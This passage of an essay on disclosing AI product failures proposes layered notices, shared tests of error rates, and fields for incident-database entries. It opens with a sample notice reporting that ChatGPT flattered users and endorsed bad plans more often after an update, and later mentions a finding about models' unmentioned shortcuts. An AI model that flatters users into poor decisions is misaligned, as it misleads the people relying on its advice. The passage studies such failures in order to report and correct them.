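> From April 24 to 29, ChatGPT was more likely than usual to agree with you and to encourage impulsive decisions. In our tests, it endorsed a bad plan in 30 of 100 cases, compared with 12 before the update. If you asked for advice about a personal decision on those dates, it's best to ask again and include a request for the case against your plan.

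The same evidence supports the user layer and the notice about invented court cases. Asking for the case against a plan might expose a sycophantic answer, but that is a guess, which OpenAI could easily test before recommending the practice. The layers also need testing. Journalists will read the specialist layer and may put its most alarming line in a headline, so separating the layers can reduce overload but can't prevent it.

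A sensible rule is for companies to notify users of a fault only when users can do something about it and checking for it is worth the effort. Under this rule, Google's finding about unmentioned shortcuts would go only to specialists. A security flaw that attackers could still exploit would go to regulators first and to everyone else once it is fixed. The company should set the publication date when it files the confidential report, because a report withheld "until publication is safe" might never be published.

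Outsiders should also be able to check the error rate. A company that writes its own test can choose easy questions, and error rates from different tests can't be compared. A shared test for each common task, along with an outside audit of a random sample of real requests, would remove most of a company's freedom to choose easy questions. Companies that want to keep their total number of users secret could publish failures per million requests instead.

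Each entry in an incident database should record the product and version, the task, who discovered the failure, whether the company has confirmed it, and whether a later version still has it. The entry should also link to the company's published failure rate or, if there isn't one, state that the number of uses is unknown. Databases should present their annual totals as counts of reports, because a rise might only mean that more people had started to report incidents, as at the Michigan hospitals.
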